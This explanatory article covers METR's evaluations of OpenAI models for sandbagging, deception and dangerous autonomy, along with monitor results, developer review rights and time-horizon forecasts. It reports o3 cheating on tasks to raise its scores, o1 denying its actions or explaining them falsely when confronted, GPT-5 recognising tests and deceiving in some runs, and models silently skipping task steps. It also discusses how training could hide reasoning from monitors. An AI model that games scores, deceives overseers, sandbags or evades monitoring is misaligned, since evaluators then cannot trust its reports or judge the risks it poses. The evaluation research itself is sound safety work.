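METR's observations make it unlikely that o3 sandbagged on all tasks. The model exceeded METR's projections from earlier trends and cheated to raise its scores, and neither fits a model trying to seem incapable. Selective sandbagging is also hard to believe. It could explain o3's weak average on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, but o3 hacked those problems far more often than any others, apparently to score higher on them.

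Asking a model about its reasoning is a poor substitute for reading it. Apollo had no access to o1's hidden chain of thought in 2024, so it asked o1 for short summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI reported that when Apollo confronted o1 about actions it had taken against its developers' wishes, o1 denied them or gave a false explanation in 99% of cases.

There is decent evidence that the reasoning itself is more informative. METR studied AI systems that used clues to answer questions they could not otherwise answer. When using a clue required reasoning, the model's chain of thought almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. OpenAI found that monitors that read GPT-5's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. It also found that GPT-5, like o3, was poor at following instructions about what its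 chain of thought should contain. A model with so little control over its written reasoning would probably have trouble keeping a complicated plan out of it.

Simple sandbagging needs less planning than that, and a model might do it with no written reasoning. Training can also teach a model to leave its cheating out of its reasoning, so an evaluator who reads the reasoning also needs to know how the developer trained the model. For o3, METR apparently had neither the reasoning nor the training details before the release. It got only a partial look afterward, in its pilot with OpenAI.

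### The GPT-5 evaluation

GPT-5 was the first of these models for which METR both had access to the model's reasoning, at least in some tests, and received answers about its training. Sato, a METR staff member, said METR had tested gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), in line with the long-term trend. METR also sorted the failures and found at least seven tasks on which GPT-5 never succeeded and METR was confident that the failures were real. An upper bound requires this kind of evidence, which METR had lacked for o1.

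METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to check 789 GPT-5 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. If the runs were independent and none contained sandbagging that the monitor could recognize, the true rate was below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. The monitor may have missed some cases. METR later found that another monitor, based on GPT-5, caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If the o4-mini monitor did equally well, the limit rises to about 0.5%, or one run in 200. This is far below the one in 14 from the o3 example, and METR could not have calculated a similar limit for o3. But the calculation covers only sandbagging that appears in the written reasoning, and at a rate of one in 200, GPT-5 could still sandbag on a single important task.

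People at METR read some of the reasoning themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was. The monitor's result did not convey this. In one run, GPT-5 correctly named METR and the task, but in others it guessed the wrong test or organization. A model has to recognize a test before it can underperform on tests alone, but METR found no sign that GPT-5 used its awareness of being tested to hide its abilities.

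Apollo Research, which had limited access to GPT-5's reasoning, found a similar pattern in its deception tests. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3, and Apollo could see deceptive reasoning before the deceptive actions. In the runs where it deceived, GPT-5 was less likely to mention that it was being tested. Apollo took this as some evidence that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, which makes good behavior in tests harder to interpret.

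The other new element was the assurance checklist, a set of questions that METR put to OpenAI. According to OpenAI, its answers included these:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring, and had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The abilities METR measured were consistent with what OpenAI expected from the increase in training compute, and OpenAI knew of no particular reason why the reasoning would be less informative than METR assumed.
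- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

With o1, METR could not tell whether OpenAI's own staff were getting much better results. For GPT-5, it could at least ask.

### What METR could now claim

From this evidence, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development significantly. Nor did it think GPT-5 was likely to be capable of rogue replication, METR's term for surviving and spreading on its own outside its developer's control. METR said these conclusions held with some margin and would probably remain true after some further incremental development.

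For o3, METR could report that it had seen no sign of such dangers. For GPT-5, it named the dangers and drew conclusions about what the model could do. METR said that background information from OpenAI gave it much more confidence in these conclusions than it had in its earlier pre-deployment evaluations. The GPT-5 result also applies indirectly to o3, because if a stronger model from the same developer probably could not do these things, o3 probably could not either, although METR was not in a position to say so in April.

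METR's conclusions about research speed and replication depended least on OpenAI. METR had measured GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours on tidy software tasks, which it considered far too short for either danger. Even if the true horizon had been twice as long, at four or five hours, METR would probably have reached the same judgment.

METR's conclusion about strategic deception depended much more on what OpenAI told it. METR had read GPT-5's reasoning itself, but that reasoning was good evidence only if training had not taught the model to hide its plans, which METR could not check. METR acknowledged that it had used no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation. METR considered this unlikely because it would have required a sudden jump in abilities or a sudden loss of honesty in the reasoning, and its argument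 that no such jump had happened relied partly on OpenAI's answers.

METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and wrote that it had assumed OpenAI's statements were true without independently verifying them. OpenAI had some incentive to answer honestly, since a specific false statement to an evaluator would be embarrassing if it came out. Honest mistakes are a more likely problem. In the same evaluation, OpenAI confirmed which checkpoint was final, then reported a day later that a bug might have affected it. The value of an answer such as "no known evidence" also depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched.

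The claim about further development was the most ambitious, and METR later found a fault in it. METR had defined "incremental" development as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, without a risky change in the model's design or in what it had access to. This made the claim close to circular, since it amounted to predicting that models that are not much more capable will not be much more dangerous. METR said that such predictions should instead refer to time or computing power, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it covered the next six months. The first test of the original claim went well. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, about 1.2 times GPT-5's, which was a smaller increase than the one from o3 to GPT-5, about 1.5 times.

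The six-month prediction also depended on confidential information. OpenAI might already have been using similarly capable models internally before it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which would put its actual progress ahead of its public releases. METR couldn't determine the size of that lead by testing the model, so it guessed 60 days and calculated a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. OpenAI then shared information about this assumption, and METR settled on an upper bound of 20 hours.

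### The right to review

OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report before publication. According to Sato, METR removed additional details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report it had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato said that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions. But they limit what outsiders can check about the checklist and the model's reasoning, the two things that made this evaluation stronger than the one for o3.

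The terms are clearer for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Both sides understood informally that the review was for trade secrets and would not affect METR's conclusions about risk, and METR says none of them changed. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned, as it did again for GPT-5.6 Sol, that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR could still publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public.

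A veto could have stopped METR from publishing an alarming conclusion, but it could not have made METR publish a reassuring one it didn't believe. So when METR writes that a model is low-risk, that is decent evidence of what METR thinks. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence that METR had no concerns, because a veto could also explain it.

METR doesn't need a developer's permission to test models that anyone can download, such as the Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of those models as done without company involvement, and its evaluations of o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 as partnerships. METR could take as long as it liked to test the Chinese models and publish what it wanted, but it tested them after their release and without the developers' answers about training.

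### What more days could and could not have fixed

With a few more weeks and no further help from OpenAI, METR could have tried better scaffolds for o3, read more of the failed runs, closed the loopholes that o3 exploited and rerun those tasks. It could also have repeated the main tests on the launch candidate if OpenAI had supplied it in time. o3's confidence interval was wide because of a shortage of long tasks rather than of testing time, and METR could have written more of those tasks before it had access to the model.

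Even with more time, METR would not have known which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, whether OpenAI's staff had better ways of running the model, or what the model wrote in its hidden reasoning. METR could have spent months on o3's outputs and still been unable to rule out careful sandbagging.

The GPT-4.5 evaluation suggests that information can partly make up for a shortage of time. METR had only a week and ran what OpenAI called quick experiments, using a scaffold it had optimized for o1. But OpenAI shared some of its internal results, in which GPT-4.5 fell between the older GPT-4o and o1. METR's own results seemed to agree, which made its findings more robust. METR thought checking a developer's results was a promising approach for outside evaluators. It works only if the developer also shares unfavorable results, and OpenAI had chosen which ones to share.

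GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a stronger example. METR spent two weeks on it, about as long as OpenAI says it had for o3, and still reached conclusions about specific dangers that covered the following six months. The difference was that METR had OpenAI's answers and could read some of the model's reasoning. It also had its work on GPT-5 to build on, so the comparison with o3 is not entirely fair. METR saw 81 reasoning transcripts, compared with several hundred for GPT-5. If none of the 81 contained sandbagging, the true rate could still have been as high as about 4%.

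Even for GPT-5, METR lacked some access it considered important. It expected models closer to dangerous levels to require much more rigorous methods, possibly including stronger elicitation by fine-tuning. In such a test, the evaluator briefly trains the model on correct solutions to practice tasks. A model that had been holding back would then probably start to succeed on similar tasks, while one that lacked the ability would improve much less. This would check directly for sandbagging without depending on the model's reasoning being honest. The test requires the developer to let outsiders modify an unreleased model, or to do the training for them.

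More access in the last weeks before a release would not solve the problem of timing, because a developer can use a model internally, and a thief can steal it, before it is released. OpenAI reported METR's view that if GPT-5 had posed one of the dangers METR examined, the best time to act would have passed by the time METR received the model. METR wanted these dangers assessed before or during training, with enough margin to cover whatever the developer built next.

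## What OpenAI, METR and forecasters concluded from the results

### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether it can release a model. When it rated o1, the framework had four risk categories, including model autonomy, and four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI could release a model rated medium or below and continue developing one rated high or below. Its Safety Advisory Group rated o1 low for autonomy. Even if the correct rating had been medium, the framework would still have allowed the release.

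OpenAI cited four of its own tests for this rating. o1 did well on interview questions for research engineers, but these take about an hour, and OpenAI pointed out that real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, o1 solved 41%, about the same as o1-preview. On MLE-bench, which uses past data science competitions, o1 earned at least a bronze medal in 24% of them when it had ten attempts at each, compared with 37% for o1-preview.

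The fourth test was the closest to METR's concerns. The full tasks included renting a graphics processor from a cloud company and setting up a server to run another language model. o1 did well on simplified parts of such tasks, but OpenAI did not credit it with completing any full task. The automatic scoring passed a few attempts by o1 and its predecessors, but OpenAI inspected them and found that the models had silently skipped major parts, for example by substituting an easier model for the one requested.

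OpenAI's reasons for the rating did not mention METR or its finding that o1 could match people with a two-hour limit. OpenAI described METR's work in a separate part of the system card, on outside testing. METR's results could have informed the rating, because OpenAI ran part of its fourth test with a simple scaffold it had written for o1-preview and o1-mini, and METR had found that o1 looked much weaker on a simple scaffold than on an adapted one.

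By April 2025, OpenAI had revised the framework to track three categories, which included AI self-improvement but not model autonomy. A model that reached the High threshold would trigger a report on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group found that o3 and o4-mini were below High in all three categories. OpenAI cited five tests to support the finding on self-improvement.

| Test | Task | Result |
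|---|---|---|
| Research engineer interviews | Answer questions and solve short coding problems | Near-perfect coding scores for both models |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software problems | 71% for a version of o3 trained only to be helpful |
| OpenAI pull requests | Reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff | o3 44%, o4-mini 39% |
| SWE-Lancer | Complete freelance software jobs | o3 earned $86,100 of a possible $453,800 |
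| PaperBench | Replicate AI research papers from scratch | o3 18%, o4-mini 24%, o1 23% |

(The SWE-Lancer figures are from July 2025, when OpenAI corrected the test.)

OpenAI concluded that the models were competent at well-specified coding but performed poorly on more open-ended, realistic work. The PaperBench scores support this. The pull request scores are harder to interpret, because 44% is a large share of the code changes sampled from OpenAI's own work, and OpenAI did not say in the card what score would have counted as High.

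METR's results again appear only in the part on outside assessments, but they fit OpenAI's surprising finding that o3 did worse than o1 and o4-mini on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers. o3 had also done poorly on METR's RE-Bench. Taken alone, the RE-Bench result could be due to chance. The PaperBench scores make a real weakness in open-ended research more likely, though PaperBench has only 20 papers.

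OpenAI called its tests lower bounds in both cards. To conclude that a model was below a threshold, it therefore needed some reason to think the model's true capability was not much higher than the tests showed. It had better ways to check this than METR did, including custom training and versions of the models that did not refuse requests. Even so, o4-mini lost points on part of SWE-Lancer because it ignored the required answer format, and OpenAI thought more elicitation might help.

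For o1, OpenAI also argued that releasing models gradually and watching how people used them would reveal what the tests had missed. This is reasonable for misuse by customers, whom OpenAI can monitor and cut off, but it would not help if someone stole a copy of the model.

### METR's argument from inability

METR reported no significant evidence of dangerous capability in o1. According to OpenAI, METR did not consider its o3 results to indicate significant catastrophic risk. Both statements are weaker than saying that the model could not cause a catastrophe, because an evaluator who looked only briefly could also find no evidence of danger.

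The stronger claim needs what safety researchers call an inability argument. METR did not set one out in full for these models, but a version that fits its results would go like this:

1. To cause a catastrophe by acting alone, an AI system would have to complete projects much longer and messier than those o3 could handle in METR's tests.
2. No prompt, scaffold or further training that someone could realistically apply to o3 would close the gap.
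3. So o3 could not cause a catastrophe by acting alone.

The best support for this argument is the size of the gap. METR estimates that building a botnet, for example, takes a person weeks. Even one 40-hour week is 26 times o3's time horizon of 92 minutes, or 4.7 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, the industry would need almost three years of new models to make up the difference. At four months per doubling, it would need about a year and a half. It would be surprising if better prompts and tools did as much for one model. Real projects are also messier than METR's tasks, which makes the gap larger.

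OpenAI's cybersecurity tests support the same conclusion. In one, o3 had to break into a simulated network modeled on a small online retailer and steal sensitive data. The attack took five steps, all using well-known techniques, but o3 had to find the weaknesses and work out the order itself. It never succeeded, even with hints. Pattern Labs, a security company that also tested o3, found that it solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Apollo Research had similarly judged that o1 could scheme in tests but did not appear skilled enough as an agent to cause a catastrophe. Apollo had not designed its tests to settle whether o1 could cause one.

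One objection is that nobody knows how long a time horizon a dangerous system would need. The only figure METR had offered was a one-hour threshold in its 2024 protocol, below which it thought catastrophic harm very unlikely. o1's horizon is below that threshold and o3's is above it. METR calculated the threshold and the models' horizons differently, and it meant the threshold to be conservative, so crossing it is not a sign of danger. But METR had no published threshold that o3 was clearly below, so it had to rely on judgment.

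Another objection is that a long project may not contain any long tasks. METR defines a task as a unit of work that can't be trivially split, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Suppose an attack consists of 100 pieces of 20 minutes each, and an agent succeeds at each piece 80% of the time, which is about o3's rate at that length. The agent has practically no chance of getting all 100 right on the first attempt. If it can check each piece and try up to five times, its chance of completing all 100 is 97%.

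That calculation assumes that the agent can tell when it has failed and that each new attempt is independent of the last. Neither assumption was safe for models of o3's generation, which tended to either always succeed or always fail at a given task. The simulated retailer was a fair test of the idea because it required a series of familiar steps, which o3 could not combine. The objection is more serious for later models that are better at noticing and fixing mistakes.

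The argument also covers only systems that act alone. When OpenAI gave o3 part of the code for the retailer attack, o3 completed it fairly reliably. So a person who already knew how to carry out the attack could have supplied what o3 lacked. METR's tests measured autonomy, not how dangerous a person and a model could be together.

The second premise was the least tested. METR had said that it could not put an upper bound on o1's capabilities, it had spent at most three weeks on o3 and o4-mini, and it could not rule out that o3 was holding back. But if the gap really is 26-fold, even a twofold or threefold error in o3's horizon would not change the conclusion. The argument was convincing mostly because of this margin, and much less because of the thoroughness of the tests. The same tests would have provided very little support for the argument if the model's horizon had already been 20 hours.

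### Risks before release

Even a perfect inability argument on release day would come too late for some risks. In a post on the limits of pre-deployment testing, METR compared such testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main danger is to the user. A powerful AI system, however, can do harm before release. Someone could steal it, or an employee could secretly misuse it. During internal use or even training, the system might also pursue goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

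METR considered training the least reversible of these steps. A company can end the risks from public or internal use by stopping that use, but someone can steal a trained model even if nobody is using it.

METR's o3 evaluation came too late to reduce any risk from OpenAI's own use of the model in the months before METR published its results. OpenAI had announced a model called o3 in December 2024, about four months earlier, although the version it released in April seems to have been different. According to OpenAI's summary of the o3 work, METR thought that testing a fully trained model lets outsiders give only "limited safety assurances". Stronger assurances might require tests during development, tests for sandbagging and an allowance for known gaps in elicitation.

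METR thought pre-deployment tests were probably necessary but wanted more emphasis on other measures. It said companies should forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at a minimum, test it for dangerous abilities before many employees use it. They should also secure the model against theft before building a stronger one, monitor its use inside the company, and publish how they decide whether to continue. METR also called for much stronger protection for whistleblowers. It acknowledged that openness can conflict with security, since keeping a model's abilities secret gives some protection against theft.

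By 2026, METR had turned this position into a proposal for developers to work with it on assessing their internal use of AI. METR recommends studying three matters:

- Alignment: what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse problems.
- Control: whether the developer's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
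- Acceleration: how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress.

The first two of these concern whether a model capable of causing harm would try to, and whether people would notice in time. The third bears on how long any safety margin will last. None of them depends on showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is an example of the wider scope. It followed an assessment exercise that METR carried out in February and March 2026. METR had said in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. The o3 evaluation, by contrast, covered two models from one company in the weeks before their release.

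METR later studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published November 2026), it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research.

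No test of a released model could have produced that estimate. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and say which findings depended on it. METR also wrote that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than they did for o3, where they could at least examine the scores.

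### Seven months or four

Forecasters were more interested in how quickly models were improving than in whether o3 was dangerous. In March 2025, METR had reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. o3 came out a month later and was above that trend. The previous leader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had come out 51 days before o3 with a time horizon of 54 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, o3 would have reached about 64 minutes, but it reached 92. Forecasters took this as a sign that time horizons were now doubling about every four months.

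A 92-minute horizon would grow to about 54 hours in three years if it doubled every seven months, and to about 785 hours, or nearly 20 working weeks, if it doubled every four months.

The o3 result was only one data point, with a wide confidence interval, and the estimated doubling time for horizons depended too much on which earlier model o3 was compared with. It was 66 days measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 107 days measured from o1. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later discussion of the trend, even the first estimate of the faster rate, which used several recent models, rested on only six data points.

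Release dates were a further problem because METR dates each model by its public release, which depends partly on business decisions. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and o3 in December. With those dates, the doubling time from o1 to o3 falls from 107 days to 80, with no change in either model's score. Shifts like this mostly average out over a trend of several years, but they can determine the doubling time calculated from two neighboring models.

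The most substantial objection was that METR's tasks resemble tasks that suit reinforcement learning. OpenAI and its competitors were putting much more computing power into that kind of training, so horizons might have jumped because the training suited the test. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the topic of each task is public, so a company could train toward the test, perhaps without meaning to. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites the related weakness that no model had succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks.

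If this explanation was right, growth should have slowed once companies used up the easy gains. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a one-time jump at o3 followed by growth closer to the historical rate, and expected doublings to take about 170 days over the next two years.

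### What the later measurements showed

Growth in AI models' time horizons did not slow down. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the doubling time for different periods. The figures are in days, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
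| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The long-run doubling time was still about seven months, but growth since 2024 had been about twice as fast on either set of tasks. People chose 2024 as the starting point after seeing that progress had sped up, which weakens the comparison. Revising the tasks also made the trend steeper, because it lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

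New models soon made the forecasts look too low. In mid-January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Cotra, who had since joined METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly reports that two models at the end of 2025 were well above the author's expectations, and that their successors beat the revised expectations too.

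METR published a larger update on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

These figures allow a rough test of forecasters' conclusions about o3. The update came 19 months after o3's release. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the best model would have reached about 10 hours by then, starting from o3's 92 minutes, or about 13 hours, starting from METR's revised estimate of 121 minutes. A horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, implies a doubling every four months or slightly more. Even counting from o3's announcement in December 2024, the doubling time is only about five months. These estimates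 are inexact because METR changed its tasks along the way, but doubling every seven months is clearly too slow.

The forecasters who switched to a four-month doubling time were therefore right about the pace, although o3's results alone were not enough evidence for the switch. By late 2026 the faster rate was so familiar that both Faisal and Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), attributed it to METR's original chart, which had shown a doubling time of seven months.

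Most errors in how METR times its tasks would also leave the trend nearly unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that doubles every model's horizon raises the whole trend line without making it steeper. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the slope. If METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and so would the newest models' horizons.

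The acceleration may be even greater than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. The best models covered most of that range in 2023 and 2024 and were beyond it in 2025. Horizons grew faster in 2025, even though they should have grown more slowly if ability had risen at a steady rate.

### Judgment and real work

The objection about the kind of task has held up better than the others. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. This matters to the worry about AI speeding up its own development, because designing evaluations is part of AI research. Models also did worse than people at scoring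 philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also found a large gap between horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores and those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These are not direct METR measurements, and the internal figures come from messy work with a lot of context, on which METR also expects much shorter horizons.

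If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would trail the benchmarks by only about a year and a half, because 33 times is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to settle whether the gap is growing. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting points, which is some evidence that coding isn't the only skill improving quickly.

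METR is also finding the strongest models harder to test. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In January, METR still lacked human completion times for most of its longest tasks, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Timing people on a week-long task means paying several skilled professionals for a week each, and some will fail the task. Judgment tasks don't need a program that can recognize the right answer, but METR's staff have to score the work themselves.

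A rough measurement was enough for o3 because the model was so far from being able to do weeks of work alone. Measurement errors matter much more for a model that can already do a week's work on METR's tasks, and METR's measurements are much less precise for tasks of that length.
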